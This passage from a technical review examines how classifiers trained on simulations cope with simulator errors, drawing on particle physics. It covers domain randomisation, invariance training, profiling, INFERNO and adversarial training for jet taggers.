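The main theoretical results on domain randomisation concern control policies, rules for choosing a robot's next action. In *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-Real Transfer*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2021) model the simulator as a set of environments that differ in how actions change the robot's situation. They assume that one of these environments is exactly the real one, although nobody knows which, and that training finds the policy with the highest average reward over the set. They bound how much less reward this policy collects in the real environment than the best possible policy would. This gap can be at most H in a task of H steps.

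They also assume that from any state, the robot can reach any other in at most D steps on average, so no mistake is irreversible. Without this assumption, the gap can grow in proportion to H. With it, and with M environments in the set, the gap is at most of the order of

D √(M³ H log(MH)).

Since this gap grows only as the square root of H, the loss per step approaches zero as tasks get longer. If every pair of environments differs noticeably in at least one situation, the gap grows even more slowly, as a power of log H.

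These results depend on the policy having a memory, so that it can use its early steps to learn which environment it is in and then behave accordingly. Chen and colleagues point out that a policy without memory cannot do this, and its worst-case gap stays proportional to H. An ordinary classifier similarly labels each input without reference to the others, so the favourable growth with H does not carry over to it.

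A simpler step in their proof does carry over. Define a classifier's excess error on a simulator as its error rate there minus the lowest rate that any classifier could achieve there. Suppose that some classifier has an excess error of at most C on each of M simulators. Ideal randomised training finds the classifier with the lowest average error over the M simulators, so its average excess is also at most C. An excess cannot be negative, but a single simulator could account for the whole sum. The excess on any one simulator, including the one that matches reality, is therefore at most

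M × C.

If C is one percentage point, this gives a limit of 10 points for 10 simulators and 100 points for 100 simulators, which rules nothing out. The factor M arises because training minimises an average, so it can do much worse on one simulator to do slightly better on all the others.

For continuous settings, Chen and colleagues replace 1/M with the probability that a random draw lands near the real setting, and they require performance to change smoothly nearby. The corresponding argument for a classifier gives an upper limit of A/ρ + Lr on its error in the real setting, where A is the average error, ρ is the probability of drawing a setting within distance r of the real one, and L is the most that the error can change per unit of distance. This limit is rarely useful when there are many parameters. If each of 20 independent parameters has a 50% chance of landing close enough to its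 real value, all 20 do so about once in a million draws, which makes A/ρ about a million times the average error. Hu and colleagues make the same criticism of the original bound, that in continuous problems randomisation hardly ever has a reasonable chance of sampling close to the real system.

### Fitting the range to real data

Developers who have some recordings from the real system can use them to choose p(v), which raises the chance of drawing a setting close to the real one. Researchers call this *offline domain randomisation*. In *Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization*, Fickinger, Bendahi and Russell (2025) study a version in which the recordings show how a robot's state changed after each action. Here p(v) is a normal distribution, and developers choose the mean and covariance that make the recordings most probable.

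They prove that as the recordings accumulate, the fitted mean converges to the true settings and the fitted spread shrinks to zero. This requires that the real system belongs to the simulated family, that the simulator's probabilities vary continuously with its settings, and that the settings lie in a known bounded region. The fitted distributions must also give every recorded event a probability above some minimum, though they show how to relax this condition. Finally, the recordings must contain enough information to identify the true settings. Recordings of a robot arm moving through empty air, for example, contain no information about the friction of its grip. In such cases, the estimate approaches the set of all distributions that explain the recordings equally well.

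These theorems are about estimating settings, so their logic applies to classifiers more directly than the bounds on reward do. In the two-feature example, suppose the developers know that only b can have an offset. They can then estimate the offset without labels by subtracting the average of a from the average of b over the deployment inputs. With 10,000 inputs, the standard error is 0.014, and subtracting the estimate from b brings the classifier's error back to about 7.9%. In the limit of unlimited data, the developers have nothing left to randomise and are training on a corrected simulation. The theorems cover only this limit, though, and do not bound how far off the fit may be after a given number of recordings.

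If the real system lies outside the family, Fickinger and colleagues show that the fit still converges to the distributions that explain the data best. These are sometimes good enough to match the real error rate. In the one-feature example, a simulator that can vary only the offset can reproduce the rise in noise from 1 to 1.5 exactly if each event receives a fresh random offset with standard deviation 1.12, so the simulated error rate matches the real one. If the real noise were smaller than the simulated noise, no distribution of offsets would reproduce it.

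### Close simulators and an unsafe policy

A simulator that is nearly right can still produce a policy that breaks a safety limit. *SPiDR* (As, Qu and colleagues, 2025) proves this with a small example. A robot chooses once between a bold and a cautious action, then enters one of two states and stays there permanently. One state yields a unit of reward and a unit of harm at every step, and the other yields neither. The robot should collect as much reward as possible while keeping its expected total harm within a budget.

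Suppose that in every simulator the bold action leads to the harmful state with probability 55% and the cautious action with probability 50%. In reality, the probabilities are 60% and 55%. The budget allows exactly the harm that a 55% probability produces. Training therefore selects the bold action, which earns more reward and stays within the budget in every simulator. On the real system, the bold action exceeds the budget by 9%, whereas the cautious action would have stayed within it. Changing p(v) would not help because all the simulators have the same probabilities. A similar example can be constructed for any discrepancy between the simulators and reality, however small, although a smaller discrepancy produces a smaller overrun.

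As and colleagues found the same problem on hardware. They used domain randomisation to train policies for a remote-controlled race car and a four-legged robot. The policies respected the harm limits in simulation but clearly exceeded them on the real machines, in five trials with the car and ten with the robot.

Their remedy relies on the fact that the real harm is at most the average simulated harm plus a term proportional to the distance between the simulated and real dynamics. Training with a penalty at least as large as that term guarantees safety. Nobody can compute the distance from simulations alone, so the method estimates it from how much the simulators' predictions vary. Policies trained with this penalty stayed within the limits on both machines. The proof that the estimate is large enough assumes that reality is close to the mixture of simulators, and the variation in their predictions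 cannot show that this is true.

A policy influences which situations it encounters, and Aljalbout and colleagues warn that policies can score well in simulation by exploiting its inaccuracies. A classifier usually has no such influence over its inputs, but it can still fail in deployment if it only narrowly passes in simulation. Suppose developers require an average error of at most 14% in the two-feature example. The classifier trained with s = 2 passes in simulation with 13.7%. If the real noise in both features is 5% larger than in any of the simulations, its average error over the same offsets is 14.7%. Developers could allow for a difference of that size by setting a lower limit in simulation, but they need evidence about the real instrument to know how much lower.

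## How can training take account of known simulation errors?

Domain randomisation discards the setting used to simulate each event, but developers know this setting and can use it in training. They can make the classifier's output independent of the setting (invariance training), give the classifier the setting as an extra input and fit its value later, or train the classifier to minimise the uncertainty of the final measurement.

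In the two-feature example, a classifier that ignores b misclassifies 15.9% of inputs whatever the offset on b, and one that subtracts the correct offset misclassifies 7.9%. Either would be easy to certify over a range of offsets because its error rate does not change with the offset, but the more accurate one requires knowing the offset.

### Invariance training

Louppe, Kagan and Cranmer (2016) introduced invariance training with a second network in *Learning to Pivot with Adversarial Networks*. In statistics, a *pivot* is a quantity whose distribution does not depend on unknown parameters. The training data are simulated events x with labels y, generated at many values z of the nuisance parameter. The classifier f scores each event. The second network r, called the adversary, receives only this score and outputs a probability distribution for z. If the scores tend to be higher at some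 values of z than at others, r can predict z better than chance.

Training alternates between two steps:

1. Hold f fixed and adjust r for several rounds to predict z from the scores as well as possible.
2. Hold r fixed and adjust f to predict the labels well while making r's predictions worse.

Let L_f be the classifier's loss and L_r the adversary's loss, each the average negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the true value. Then f minimises and r maximises

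L_f − λ L_r,

where λ sets the price of dependence on z. With λ = 0, this reduces to smearing.

The adversary's lowest possible loss is the uncertainty (entropy) about z that remains given the score. This entropy is largest when the score carries no information about z, so maximising it pushes f towards independence from z. Louppe and colleagues prove that if some classifier is both optimal and independent of z, the ideal solution of this game is such a classifier, but they don't prove that the alternating procedure reaches it. Often no such classifier exists because the best boundary depends on z, and developers then have to choose λ.

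The adversary in invariance training is unrelated to adversarial examples, which are inputs changed slightly, within a stated limit, to make the classifier err. This adversary never changes an input, and it may still be easy to make a classifier err with small, deliberate changes to its inputs even if its scores are independent of an energy scale.

If the distribution of a classifier's scores within each class is exactly the same at every setting, the true and false positive rates are constant too, so an error rate measured at one setting holds at all of them. Invariance of the scores over both classes together gives a weaker guarantee. It keeps the share of accepted inputs constant, but false positives could still rise if true positives fell by the same amount. Louppe and colleagues describe both kinds of invariance. In practice the invariance is only approximate, so developers still have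 to measure the error across the settings.

In the two-feature example, suppose the training offsets have a standard deviation of 2. At λ = 0, the classifier gives b one-fifth the weight of a and misclassifies 12.0% of inputs without an offset. Raising λ reduces b's weight towards zero, and the error rate on these inputs rises towards 15.9%. If offsets of any size are possible, no classifier that is exactly invariant within each class can have an error rate below 15.9% on these inputs, however complicated it is.

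Louppe and colleagues tested the method by separating jets produced by W bosons from ordinary jets. The nuisance parameter was pileup, the extra proton collisions that overlap with the one of interest. They used an extreme version with two settings, no pileup or an average of 50 extra collisions, and required invariance to pileup only for background events. They measured success by the significance a search would reach with 1,000 background and 100 signal events, allowing for systematic uncertainty.

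Without the adversary, the best significance was about 7, and training on the mixture of both settings (smearing) brought no visible gain over training on the nominal setting alone. With λ = 10 the best significance rose to about 7.8, but with λ = 500 it fell again because the penalty reduced the classifier's accuracy too much. These figures are averages over five training runs in a simulated search, so they show that the method can help when the chosen nuisance parameter is the actual source of error.

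### Parameterised classifiers and profiling

A parameterised classifier keeps its dependence on the nuisance parameter by taking the parameter's value as an input. Developers train it on events simulated at many values, so it learns a different decision boundary for each value. The true value is unknown in deployment, but many events usually share it, and their overall distribution contains information about it.

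Physicists extract this information by *profiling*. Let μ be the quantity they want to measure, such as the amount of signal, and ν the nuisance parameter. The likelihood L(μ, ν) is the probability of the observed data at given values of both, multiplied by a factor that describes what calibration measurements indicate about ν. For each value of μ, physicists find the ν that makes the likelihood largest. They then compare the result with the overall maximum:

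Λ(μ) = max_ν L(μ, ν) / max_{μ′,ν} L(μ′, ν).

In large samples, the values of μ for which −log Λ(μ) is at most 0.5 form a 68.3% confidence interval. The interval is wider than it would be if ν were known, because changing ν can partly reproduce the effect of changing μ.

Suppose a physicist wants to estimate the share of positives among 10,000 deployment inputs in the two-feature example. The true share is one half, and calibration leaves the offset on b uncertain by 0.5. The table gives the standard error of the estimated share for several analyses. Every row except the first uses the whole distribution of the listed quantities.

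| Data used | Offset on b | Standard error of the share |
|---|---|---|
| Number of inputs with a + b above 0 | Uncertain, not profiled | 6.2 points |
| Distribution of a | Irrelevant | 0.67 points |
| Distribution of a + b | Profiled | 0.66 points |
| Joint distribution of a and b | Profiled | 0.60 points |
| Joint distribution of a and b | Known | 0.57 points |

Counting inputs above a threshold works poorly because an offset of 0.5 changes the count as much as a six-point change in the share does. The full distribution of the nominal classifier's score, a + b, separates the two effects, since an offset moves both peaks sideways and a change in the share alters their heights. Using a and b jointly is better still because the average of b − a equals the offset in both classes. Profiling thus recovers most of what the physicist would gain from knowing the offset. Even a + b does slightly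 better than a alone if the physicist fits its whole distribution.

For real detectors nobody can write down the joint distribution of the inputs. Cranmer, Pavez and Louppe (2016) show in *Approximating Likelihood Ratios with Calibrated Discriminative Classifiers* how a classifier can stand in for it. To compare two settings θ₀ and θ₁ of all the parameters, one needs the ratio p(x | θ₀)/p(x | θ₁). They prove that if a score s(x) rises or falls steadily with this ratio, then

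p(x | θ₀)/p(x | θ₁) = p(s(x) | θ₀)/p(s(x) | θ₁).

The right-hand side uses only one number per event, so histograms of simulated scores are enough to estimate it. A classifier trained to distinguish events simulated at θ₀ from those simulated at θ₁ has such a score. To avoid training a new network for each pair of settings, Cranmer and colleagues draw both settings at random, simulate an event from each, and train one classifier on the events and the two settings.

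One approach separates training from calibration, the step that estimates the score histograms. If the classifier is poor but the histograms are right, the confidence interval is wider but still valid. However, the histograms must be right at every simulator setting the fit might try, which can take many simulations. Because the histograms also come from the simulator, calibrating correctly against it does not make the interval valid if no setting matches the real instrument.

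*Uncertainty Aware Learning for High Energy Physics* (Ghosh, Nachman and Whiteson, 2021) compares a parameterised classifier with nominal training, randomised training and invariance training. Its simplest example has two features. The signal is centred at (cos z, sin z) and the background at the opposite point, so changing z rotates the best boundary, whereas an offset would only shift it. The nominal classifier is trained with z = π/4. Its AUC is 0.978 when that value is correct and 0.924 when z is really π/2. The parameterised classifier reaches 0.978 in both cases when given the correct z. An exactly invariant classifier could not separate the classes at all.

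Ghosh and colleagues then used simulated decays of Higgs bosons to tau leptons (heavier relatives of the electron), with the energy scale of the taus as the nuisance parameter. They trained the parameterised classifier at 24 values between 0.7 and 1.4 times the nominal scale and profiled the scale in the final fit. At true scales of 0.8, 1.0 and 1.1, its interval was about as narrow as that of a classifier trained for the true scale. The nominal classifier matched it only at 1.0. The study has one nuisance parameter, and they built the simulated "observed" data and the fit's histograms from the same events, so the study tests the method's precision more than its reliability.

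Profiling suits an experiment that collects many events under the same conditions and reports one number. It helps less when each input must be classified immediately or arrives under its own conditions, because no group of inputs then shares a setting to fit.

### Training for the final measurement

A classifier with the lowest error rate does not necessarily give the most precise measurement. de Castro and Dorigo (2018) therefore dropped the classification loss altogether in *INFERNO*, short for inference-aware neural optimisation. Their network sorts events into bins, and training minimises the expected variance of the quantity of interest after allowing for the nuisance parameters. Each training step works as follows:

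1. Simulate a batch of events at the nominal settings and run the network on them. It has one output per bin, and an event belongs to the bin with the largest output.
2. Add up the events in each bin. A strict assignment would jump from one bin to another and have no useful gradient, so during training each event is shared among the bins by a softmax, a smooth function that gives most of the event to the largest output.
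3. Form the likelihood of these counts, treating each as a Poisson variable, and include any calibration constraints on the nuisance parameters.
4. Calculate the second derivatives of the negative log-likelihood with respect to all the parameters. They form the *Fisher information matrix* I, which describes how sharply the data constrain each parameter and which parameters can imitate each other.
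5. Invert the matrix. The diagonal entry for the parameter of interest, (I⁻¹)_kk, approximates its variance with the nuisance parameters profiled. Use this entry as the loss and adjust the network to reduce it.

The method requires derivatives of the bin counts with respect to the settings. A differentiable simulator would supply them, but physicists can often approximate a setting's effect by shifting some features or reweighting events. The Fisher matrix describes only small changes around the nominal settings, so the loss may understate the effect of large errors.

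The two-feature example shows how the objective changes the classifier. Suppose the physicist again estimates the share of positives by counting, with the offset uncertain by 0.5 and no profiling. With 10,000 inputs, the weight on b that minimises the total uncertainty is about 0.1% of a's, and the standard error is 0.73 points. With only 100 inputs, random fluctuations matter more, and the best weight on b is about one seventh of a's. The standard error is then 7.0 points, compared with 7.3 without b and 8.6 with equal weights. How much a classifier should rely on a doubtful feature therefore depends on how much data the measurement will have, which neither the classification loss nor the invariance penalty includes. De Castro and Dorigo similarly criticise invariance training because an invariant classifier may not be optimal for either classification or the measurement.

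Dorigo and de Castro Manzano report in their review that INFERNO gave better measurements than an optimal classifier's score in a synthetic problem with up to three nuisance parameters. This is possible because the optimal classifier separates the classes at fixed values of these parameters and need not preserve information about the values. *Application of Inferno to a Top Pair Cross Section Measurement* (2023) applies the method to public data from the CMS experiment, and the CMS Collaboration (2025) has developed uncertainty-aware training for its own analyses in *Development of systematic uncertainty-aware neural network trainings for binned-likelihood analyses*.

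### Smaller quoted uncertainties and unchanged errors

All these methods depend on the developers having varied the right settings. *A Cautionary Tale of Decorrelating Theory Uncertainties* (Ghosh and Nachman, 2021) shows how invariance training can hide errors when they have not. It examines theory uncertainties, such as the two-point variation between the Pythia and Herwig generators. If a classifier gives the same result on both generators, the usual procedure assigns it no uncertainty from this source. But real collisions need not resemble either generator, so the agreement may only mean that the physicists can no longer estimate the error.

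To test this, they used a generator called Sherpa as a stand-in for the truth and kept it out of the training. They trained one network on Pythia events to separate W-boson jets from ordinary jets by seven features, such as the jet's mass and measures of its two-pronged shape. They trained another network on both Pythia and Herwig events, alongside an adversary that predicted the generator from the network's score and the true label.

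At the threshold that accepts 10% of W jets, the nominal network's background rejection differed by about 40% between Pythia and Herwig. Invariance training reduced this difference to about 20%, but also lowered rejection overall. The difference between Pythia and Sherpa stayed nearly the same, even though Sherpa, like Herwig, uses cluster hadronisation here. Physicists with only Pythia and Herwig would have halved their quoted uncertainty, although the classifier had become no more reliable on a generator outside the training set.

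The same thing happened with an uncertainty that varies continuously. Physicists calculate collision rates as a series and stop after a few terms. The truncated result depends on an arbitrary energy, the factorisation scale, which would have no effect if the calculation were complete. Physicists usually estimate the uncertainty from the missing terms by halving and doubling this scale and taking the range of results. Ghosh and Nachman trained networks to separate events with a single top quark from events with a W boson and jets. They trained on the lowest-order calculation and simulated the top-quark events again with the next term included, to serve as a reference for the truth.

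At 10% efficiency, the nominal network let through about one background event in 75, and its rejection was about 15% lower when the top-quark events came from the more accurate calculation. Training the network to be invariant to the scale roughly halved its background rejection. This training narrowed the band from scale variations by a factor of two or more, but the difference between the two calculations stayed about the same or grew. In both tests, then, invariance training would have given the physicists a less accurate classifier and a smaller quoted uncertainty, without reducing the actual error.

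A similar effect appears in the two-feature example if the developers vary only the offset on b. A classifier that leaves out b has an error of 15.9% at every offset they try, so its variation envelope has zero width. But if the real offset of 2 is on a, this classifier errs on 42.1% of inputs, compared with 25.1% for the nominal classifier.

Ghosh and Nachman argue that even if Sherpa were added to the training, some other variation would always remain outside it as long as nobody has a complete list of the ways the theory can be wrong. Sherpa is also itself a simulator, so the difference between it and Pythia is not the true error either. This objection holds for the jet test but is much weaker against the other test, where the reference contains a term that the training simulation is known to lack. Tuning the adversary better would shrink the gap between Pythia and Herwig further but would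 not solve the problem of the untested generator.

Ghosh and Nachman accept that making a classifier invariant to nuisance parameters can still reduce a real uncertainty when the parameters have a clear statistical meaning and together describe the whole error. A calibrated energy scale comes much closer to meeting these conditions than a choice between generators does. Even when both conditions hold, Ghosh and Nachman suggest that profiling may be better if the classifier's accuracy depends strongly on the parameter.

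Profiling has the same problem with theory uncertainties, and the warning extends to uncertainty-aware and inference-aware training. A fit that can move only between Pythia and Herwig may settle on a point between them with a small reported error, although the real process lies elsewhere. Profiling does make the problem easier to detect, because physicists can check whether the data constrain the nuisance parameter more tightly than seems plausible. With invariance training, it is sensible to keep at least one generator out of the training and use it only for testing. Comparing generators then remains informative, though it has the usual weaknesses of a two-point variation.

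### Evidence from a Higgs benchmark

The FAIR Universe Higgs Uncertainty Challenge is a public competition on measuring a signal when the simulation has known errors. He, Krause and Wang (2025) describe it and test their own method on its data in *Higgs Signal Strength Estimation with Machine Learning under Systematic Uncertainties*. Entrants estimate the signal strength μ, the amount of Higgs signal relative to the standard prediction, and give a 68.3% confidence interval. About 966 Higgs decays to tau leptons are expected among some 946,000 background events. Three nuisance parameters affect the measured energies of taus, jets and missing momentum, and three others affect the amounts of background.

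He and colleagues trained a graph neural network, which represents the particles in an event as connected nodes. For every training event, they generated 100 copies with different calibration settings and averaged the loss over them. The network did not receive the settings as input. They class this as a decorrelation technique, but it uses no adversary and has the same objective as smearing. In the final fit, they profiled all six nuisance parameters using score histograms simulated at 11,849 combinations of the three calibration settings.

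They also trained the same network on nominal events only. The comparison shows how little the nuisance-aware training changed the classifier:

| Measure | Nuisance-aware | Nominal |
|---|---|---|
| AUC on nominal events | 0.8901 | 0.8883 |
| Average shift of the signal's score distribution | 0.01282 | 0.01296 |
| Average width of the 68.3% interval | 0.634 | 0.897 |
| Share of intervals containing the true μ | 67.0% | 65.2% |

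Training on varied settings reduced the shift by only 1%, where the shift is the average distance from the score distribution at the nominal setting to the distribution at each of the other settings. The variation envelopes of the two networks largely overlap for the signal and all three backgrounds. The nuisance-aware network's envelope is slightly narrower, mainly at extreme scores, where there are few events.

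The intervals differ far more, by 29%, but this difference may not come from training alone. The fit for the nominal network used a quadratic formula to interpolate between only ten simulated settings, instead of the dense grid. He and colleagues therefore attribute the narrower intervals to the training and the interpolation together. The two networks respond so similarly to the settings that the interpolation may well account for most of the gain. Interpolation certainly matters, because when they kept the nuisance-aware network but thinned the grid to 275 points, the average width rose from 0.634 to 0.691. Testing the nominal network with the dense grid would show how much of the gain comes from each.

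The two leading entries in the challenge had average interval widths of 0.460 and 0.497, and 66.8% and 67.0% of their intervals contained the true value. He and colleagues caution that their test procedure differed, so the widths are not strictly comparable. The leading entry fitted individual events without sorting them into bins, which preserves more information. The runner-up, trained across many nuisance settings, combined a classifier with a normalising flow, a network that models a probability distribution through a series of reversible transformations. He and colleagues also expect their own averaging over settings to lose some precision, the drawback of smearing that Duarte and colleagues describe.

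Coverage, the share of intervals that contain the true value, is the figure closest to a certificate. He et al. estimated it from 50,000 simulated experiments, with μ drawn evenly between 0 and 3. They found coverage of 67.0%, 1.3 points below the 68.3% target. The shortfall is small in practice, but it is about six times the sampling error and so unlikely to be chance.

The coverage also depends on the challenge's description of the errors. The test data came from the same simulator as the training data, and the six nuisance parameters were the only possible sources of error. The benchmark includes no theory uncertainties that change the shapes of the distributions, the kind that misled invariance training in Ghosh and Nachman's tests. He and colleagues state that the coverage is conditional on this model, and that an actual collider analysis would need to add such effects and validate the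 method again.

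## How does adversarial training compare?

The training methods described so far require developers to list the simulator settings that may be wrong. In adversarial training, developers instead set a budget for how far each input may move, then train the classifier on adversarial examples within it. In principle this covers unmodelled shifts too, because the budget applies whatever caused the change. But simulator errors rarely change inputs the way an adversary would, and there is little evidence so far that the method helps with real data.

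### The min-max objective and two attacks

Let δ be a change to an input and β the budget, the largest change allowed in any one feature. (Most papers write ε for the budget, but ε already denotes the error limit of a certificate here.) Adversarial training looks for the classifier f that minimises

E_{(x,y)} [ max_{|δᵢ| ≤ β} ℓ(f(x + δ), y) ].

The inner maximum is the loss after the worst allowed change to each input, and the outer minimum adjusts the classifier to keep that loss low. The corresponding error rate, the *robust error*, is the share of inputs that the classifier gets wrong after at least one allowed change. If one can turn the simulated data into the deployment data by changing each feature by at most β and keeping the labels the same, the error in deployment cannot exceed the robust error.

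Finding the exact maximum for a neural network is usually impractical, so developers approximate it. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) treats the loss as a linear function near x. If gᵢ is the derivative of the loss with respect to feature i, the change δ raises the loss by about δ₁g₁ + … + δₙgₙ. This sum is largest when every feature moves by the full budget in the direction of its derivative's sign, which gives

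x_adv = x + β · sign(∇ₓ ℓ(f(x), y)).

The predicted rise is β(|g₁| + … + |gₙ|), so many small derivatives can add up to a large effect. For a classifier that compares a weighted sum with a threshold, FGSM finds the exact worst change. But the loss of a neural network is curved, so a single step may produce a harmless change.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes several smaller steps of size η and recalculates the gradient after each one:

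x_{t+1} = clip(x_t + η · sign(∇ₓ ℓ(f(x_t), y))).

The clip function moves any feature that has shifted more than β from its starting value back to the edge of the allowed range. The changes PGD finds are usually more harmful than those FGSM finds, but each step requires another forward and backward pass through the network. *Deep Learning for Jet Algorithm* (De Moor, 2024), a thesis on taggers for the CMS experiment, estimates the training time for a large transformer. Ordinary training took about a day. FGSM would double that, and PGD with six steps would take about a week. Most published applications use 20 to 40 steps.

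Both attacks give only a lower bound on the inner maximum, since a better attack might find a change that raises the loss further. A low error under attack is therefore not a certificate. A certificate would need an upper bound, such as those that certified defences calculate.

### Per-input changes and shared shifts

An adversary can move each input in the direction that is worst for that input, whereas a simulator error usually moves many inputs in a related way. In the one-feature example, a shared offset of 0.5 moves only the negatives towards the threshold and gives an error rate of 18.8%. An adversary with a budget of 0.5 per input moves the negatives up and the positives down, which raises the error rate to 30.9%. A budget of 0.11 would raise the error rate as much as the shared offset of 0.5 does.

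The 30.9% is a valid upper limit for any shared offset of up to 0.5. It also covers offsets that vary from one input to the next, which a test of shared offsets would miss. But it greatly overstates the harm if the offset is shared. Adversarial training can't reduce the 30.9%, because the best threshold against this adversary is still 0.

In the two-feature example, adversarial training can make the classifier rely less on b. Suppose the adversary can change b by up to 2 but cannot change a. The table compares three classifiers that differ only in their weight on b.

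| Weight of b relative to a | No offset | Shared offset of 2 on b | Adversary moves b by up to 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (nominal) | 7.9% | 25.1% | 50.0% |
| 1/5 (random offsets, s = 2) | 12.0% | 13.7% | 21.6% |
| 0 (b left out) | 15.9% | 15.9% | 15.9% |

The best linear classifier against this adversary ignores b, so it misclassifies 15.9% of inputs whatever the offset on b. If the real problem is instead a shared offset of at most 2, the classifier with a weight of one fifth never misclassifies more than 13.7%. In that case, preparing for the adversary raises the error rate by at least 2.2 percentage points.

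When the budget β on b is below 1, which is half the distance between the class means, the best linear classifier gives b a weight of 1 − β relative to a. A budget of 0.8 produces the same classifier as random offsets with s = 2, so in this example the two methods differ only in how strongly they discount b. At budgets of 1 or more, adversarial training ignores b completely, while random offsets always give it some weight.

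If the adversary may also move a by the same amount, and that amount is below 1, both weights shrink equally and the result is the nominal classifier again. An equal budget for every feature therefore gives no extra protection against errors in b, even if b is the only doubtful feature. It shifts weight away from features that separate the classes poorly, which aren't necessarily the ones the simulator gets wrong. Developers can train this way without knowing anything about the simulator's errors, but they need that knowledge to choose sensible budgets.

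### Jet-tagging tests in simulation

Stein, Coubez and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Robustness of Jet Tagging Algorithms with Adversarial Training*, applied FGSM to a network that separates b-jets, c-jets and light-jets. They used about 11.5 million jets from a public dataset, simulated with a fast approximation of the ATLAS detector. The network had five hidden layers of 100 nodes and took 184 inputs, from measurements of individual tracks to summaries of the whole jet. The researchers rescaled each input to a standard deviation of 1, so the FGSM budget is a fraction of a standard deviation.

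One network was trained on the nominal simulation. Another was trained only on jets modified by FGSM with a budget of 0.01, with the modifications recalculated for every batch against the current network. Each network was then tested on attacks built against it, because the changes that harm one most may not harm the other. These attacks had budgets of up to 0.05, could not change any value by more than 25%, and left whole-number inputs, such as the count of tracks, unchanged. Even the largest attack altered the histograms of the inputs only slightly, within the 10–20% disagreement that physicists typically find between recorded and simulated jets.

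With a budget of 0.05, the attack lowered the nominal network's AUC for b-jets against light-jets from 0.946 to 0.883. At the threshold that accepts 1% of light-jets, its b-jet efficiency fell from 73% to 60%. If real jets differed from simulated ones in this way, the scale factor would be 0.82.

Adversarial training made the network more robust with almost no loss of performance on unmodified jets. On those jets, both the adversarially trained and nominal networks had an AUC of 0.946 for b-jets against light-jets. For c-jets against light-jets, the AUC was 0.757 with adversarial training and 0.759 for the nominal network. Under attack, the AUC for c-jets against light-jets dropped by about 21% for the nominal network and 8.2% for the adversarially trained one.

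Stein and colleagues also attacked the nominal network after different numbers of passes through the training data. Until training levelled off, longer training raised the AUC on unmodified jets and lowered it on attacked ones, so the network was most robust after the first few passes. Gambhir and colleagues found a similar trade-off between accuracy and resilience across different designs, but here it appears within a single network as it learns. Stein and colleagues conclude that training for the highest performance on simulated data is not necessarily advisable. The adversarially trained network's vulnerability grew much less as its accuracy improved.

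They looked for an explanation in a track's signed impact parameter, which measures how far the track misses the collision point. Tracks in b-jets tend to have positive values, because particles containing a bottom quark travel a short distance before they decay. A stronger attack on the nominal network, with a budget of 0.1, mostly raised the values for light-jets and lowered them for b-jets, the reverse of the usual pattern. Against the adversarially trained network, the same attack raised and lowered the values about equally often for both kinds of jet. The researchers infer that the loss around each jet had become nearly flat, so the attack had no clearly harmful direction to follow.

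FGSM changes every input separately, so the summary quantities of an attacked jet no longer match the tracks they summarise. A real detector fault that displaced the tracks would also change the summaries. Stein and colleagues tested only on simulated data, and they say adversarial training would improve results on real data only if the attacks resemble the simulation's actual errors.

### The direction of simulation errors

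In a follow-up paper, *Improving robustness of jet tagging algorithms with adversarial training*, Stein (2023) raises the main objection to that assumption. An attack uses the network's gradient, but neither nature nor a simulator has access to the network, so it is unrealistic to expect simulation errors to shift every input in the direction that raises the loss fastest.

An example with 100 independent features shows how much the direction matters. Each feature follows N(−0.1, 1) for negatives and N(+0.1, 1) for positives. The sum of the features separates the classes as well as the single feature in the one-feature example, so the best classifier has an error rate of 15.9%. The table gives this classifier's error rate when every feature moves by 0.1, a tenth of a standard deviation.

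| Change of 0.1 in every feature | Error rate |
|---|---|
| None | 15.9% |
| Up or down at random for each feature, the same for all inputs | typically 16.0% |
| Up in every feature, for all inputs | 26.1% |
| Worst direction for each input | 50.0% |

When the directions are unrelated to the classifier, the shifts nearly cancel in the sum. An attack can therefore reduce a classifier to guessing, while an ordinary simulator error of the same size would do almost no harm. Real errors can fall anywhere between these cases. For example, a misaligned detector shifts many track measurements together, which may or may not be harmful.

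Training a network to withstand input changes in the worst direction could still help it handle milder changes. Stein reports that the adversarially trained network from the 2022 study also outperformed the nominal one when the researchers shifted the inputs systematically up or down or added random noise. These tests resemble simulator errors more closely than FGSM does, although they also used simulated jets.

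In the follow-up, Stein also examined the idea that adversarial training flattens the loss. She varied one randomly chosen jet's transverse momentum and angle to the beam by up to half a standard deviation each way, and calculated both networks' loss at each point on a 500 by 500 grid. The nominal network's loss was generally lower but changed with both features. The adversarially trained network's loss was flatter and hardly depended on the angle. This fits the explanation, but the test covered only one jet and two features, neither especially useful for identifying flavour.

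Stein accepts that adversarial methods can hardly deal with differences between event generators. She expects them to help mainly with small distortions, such as those caused by the detector's limited precision.

### Agreement with recorded collisions

CMS applied FGSM training to DeepJet, an established tagger with about 650 inputs, and compared its scores on simulated and recorded jets. *HHH Whitepaper* (Abouabid, Arhrib et al., 2024), a review of searches for events with three Higgs bosons, describes the test. It used collisions with two muons from a probable Z boson, a selection rich in light jets. The ratio of recorded to simulated jets oscillated across the range of scores with nominal training, and simulation and data agreed better with adversarial training.

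The two accounts of this tagger differ on whether the improvement came with lower accuracy on unmodified jets. Abouabid and colleagues describe the accuracy as similar to that of the nominal tagger, while De Moor reports that it was worse. The disagreement matters because a classifier can agree better with recorded data just by making less use of its inputs. For example, a classifier that gave every jet the same score would agree perfectly but be useless.

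Stein (2023) made a more direct comparison in *A modern framework for jet tagger development*. She trained a Particle Transformer, a more accurate design than DeepJet, once on nominal inputs and once with FGSM. After checking that the two versions had similar ROC curves and AUC values in simulation, she ran both on collisions that CMS recorded in 2017. The adversarially trained version agreed much better with the data for all three scores she examined. An uncertainty band wide enough to cover the nominal version's discrepancies would also have covered nearly all of the adversarially trained version's, but not the reverse.

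Both versions used the same design and the same collisions, so adversarial training is a plausible cause of the improvement. But the selection was again rich in light jets, so the test mostly concerns jets that a b-tagger should reject and provides little information about its efficiency for b-jets. The test includes only statistical uncertainties. Stein argues that systematic variations would affect the selected events equally for both versions, but those variations could still change the two score distributions by different amounts. She did not calculate scale factors.

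### RobustParT and UParT

De Moor also tried FGSM training on the Particle Transformer, but it failed. He attributes this to *catastrophic overfitting*, in which a network becomes resistant to the attack used in training but loses its robustness to others. Accuracy on unmodified jets also fell, and changing the budget or learning rate did not solve the problem. Stein's FGSM-trained transformer showed no such loss, so the outcome probably depends on training details.

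He and his colleagues therefore developed an attack that uses the size of each derivative as well as its sign. In the normed gradient method (NGM), feature i becomes

xᵢ + β sᵢ gᵢ / ‖g‖,

where sᵢ is the feature's typical spread and ‖g‖ is the length of the gradient. Features with more influence on the loss move further. A later version, the rectified method (R-NGM), leaves out sᵢ.

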